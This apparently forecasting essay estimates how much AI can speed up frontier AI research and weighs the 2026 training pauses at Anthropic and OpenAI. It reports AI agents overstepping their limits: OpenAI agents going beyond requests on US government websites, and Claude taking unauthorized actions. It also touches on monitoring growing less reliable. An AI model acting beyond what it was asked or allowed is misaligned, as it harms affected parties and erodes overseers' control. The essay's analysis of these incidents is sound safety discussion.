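For most projects in the table, the share of the work that AI can speed up matters more than the size of the speedup. Raising that share from 60% to 80% at a tenfold speedup helps more than raising the speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold while the share stays at 60%. For example, AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one operation cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. This implies that the operation took up about 5% of the total, so even making it instant would have saved only about 5%.

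### The part that AI cannot speed up

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of the fixed part's size. The project took about two years from planning to release, and Epoch AI estimated that the final run lasted 90 to 165 days, or 12–23% of that time. If everything else had been instant, the project would have been 4.4 to 8.1 times as fast. The real limit on the speedup was lower, because OpenAI also needed machine time for its de-risking runs and for training after the main run. According to The Decoder, Amodei has said that pretraining alone can take months.

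Experiments are probably a bigger obstacle than the final run, because they use more computing power and faster coding does not add chips to run them. But AI can help researchers choose better experiments. If they could learn as much from half as many, the experimental work would go twice as fast on the same chips.

Engineering can also shorten a run. Meta's work on handling failures raised the share of time spent on useful work on 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80%, which would cut a 150-day run to about 83 days. People did that engineering, but it is mostly software, and AI may be able to find more savings of this kind. It is therefore a mistake to treat the full length of a run as time that AI cannot reduce.

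Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts of the work happen one after another, but some parts of an AI project happen at the same time. Suppose a company needs 24 months to build a data center, 18 months to write the software during construction, and then three months to train the model. The project takes 27 months. If AI cuts the software work to two months, the project still takes 27 months, because the company has to wait for the data center. If the data center already exists, the same help cuts the project from 21 months to five. The benefit depends on what the company is waiting for, so a company with plenty of chips should gain much more from AI engineers than one that is short of chips.

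### More code and less understanding

AI may also make silent errors harder to catch, because people understand less of what they have built. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI finished only slightly sooner and scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. People who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who let it do the work. The trial measured what beginners learned in about an hour, so it is only indirect evidence about experts at a large laboratory.

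Automated tests do not catch every problem. In another study, METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Many of their objections concerned quality or style, and the study used older models. But a training run can also pass its tests and still have a fault, as Hugging Face found with SmolLM3.

The problem could grow quickly. Suppose a team makes 100 changes to its training software each month, 2% of them contain a silent error, and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. One error gets through every five months. With AI, the team makes 400 changes a month with the same error rate, but its busier reviewers catch only 70% of the errors. Then 2.4 errors get through every month, 12 times as many. AI can review code too, but an AI reviewer would have to catch about 92% of the errors that people missed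 to return to one every five months.

AI reviewers may be able to catch errors that people miss, since AI systems have already found many security flaws in software that experts had checked for years. Errors that also affect the AI reviewer, or that two models miss for the same reason, are harder to catch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks laboratories may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

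### The pauses of 2026

To start or continue a large run, a developer now also has to be satisfied that it can control the model and keep others from stealing it. In 2026 this condition stopped work at both leading American laboratories.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company was aiming for a "higher standard of safety". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior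 leaders. They came mainly from the teams that build and run its models.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. But the delay could also set the company back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The change in staffing may matter more in the long run. If losing those people slowed the company's work on new abilities by 5% for two years, it would lose about another five weeks.

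OpenAI paused training twice. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold, to strengthen its safeguards after a security incident in July and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives these reasons, and Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives the length. In September, it paused training of its latest models after its agents had gone beyond what people asked them to do on government websites. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. But an Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), dates the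 decision to pause to 25 September, which would make the pause only about six days long.

### What a pause says about the design

A six-week safety pause and a six-week technical failure move the date of a model equally far, but they should have different effects on a forecaster's confidence in the design. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a design is sound. A large run has a 20% chance of failing if the design is sound and a 60% chance if it isn't. After one failure, the chance that the design is sound falls to

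$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.44$$

or 44%. If the company instead chooses to wait for better security, and would have done so whether or not the design was sound, the chance stays at 70%.

Anthropic's delay seems close to this second case. OpenAI's pauses are harder to classify. The company chose to stop, but partly because its agents had done things nobody had asked for. That is a technical fault in training, since the model learned something other than the intended behaviour. It is little evidence that the design lacks ability. OpenAI paused in August partly because its next model might be more capable than its safeguards could handle, which if anything suggests that the design was working. But the agents' behaviour is evidence that current methods do not reliably produce a system people can safely leave to work alone, which some definitions of AGI require.

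A company might also describe a technical problem as a safety decision because that sounds better to investors. There is no sign that either company did so in 2026. Outside evaluators could make such claims easier to check, and in his September essay Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-like access, including to its training process.

### Will the pauses stay short?

So far, safety pauses have lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI's did not stop it from releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Some of the work also needs doing only once, since a company can reuse secured training systems for its next model. Commercial pressure is strong, and a company that waits too long may fall behind its rivals. The American government is unlikely to make every company wait. In September, Condon reported, President Trump said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". Even Amodei (2026)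 opposes a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

There are stronger reasons to think pauses will recur. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in July. Including that pause, the two companies announced four pauses or delays in about three months. Each more capable model can fail in new ways, so existing safeguards may not be enough.

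Companies' statements that they don't need to slow down are not a reliable guide to whether they will. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. Three and a half months later, it postponed its next big run. Investors did not seem to mind, since Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

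Pauses delay the field less when they happen at different times. OpenAI stopped in August and September, and Anthropic's delay began in November, so at least one of the two could continue its largest runs for much of the autumn. A law could make both companies pause at once. Amodei wants legislation that blocks the training or release of models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

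Such waiting periods could cancel most of the time AI saves. Suppose 24 months of work remain before AGI, measured at the speed of people working without AI, and AI makes that work 2.2 times as fast, as in the earlier example. The work then takes 11 months. If developers have to wait five times, 14-day waits bring the total to a little over 13 months, but waits of 60 to 90 days bring it to between 21 and 26 months, about as long as the work would take without AI. These totals are upper bounds, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the waits. But although faster AI shortens most engineering delays, it would not shorten a waiting period set in days.
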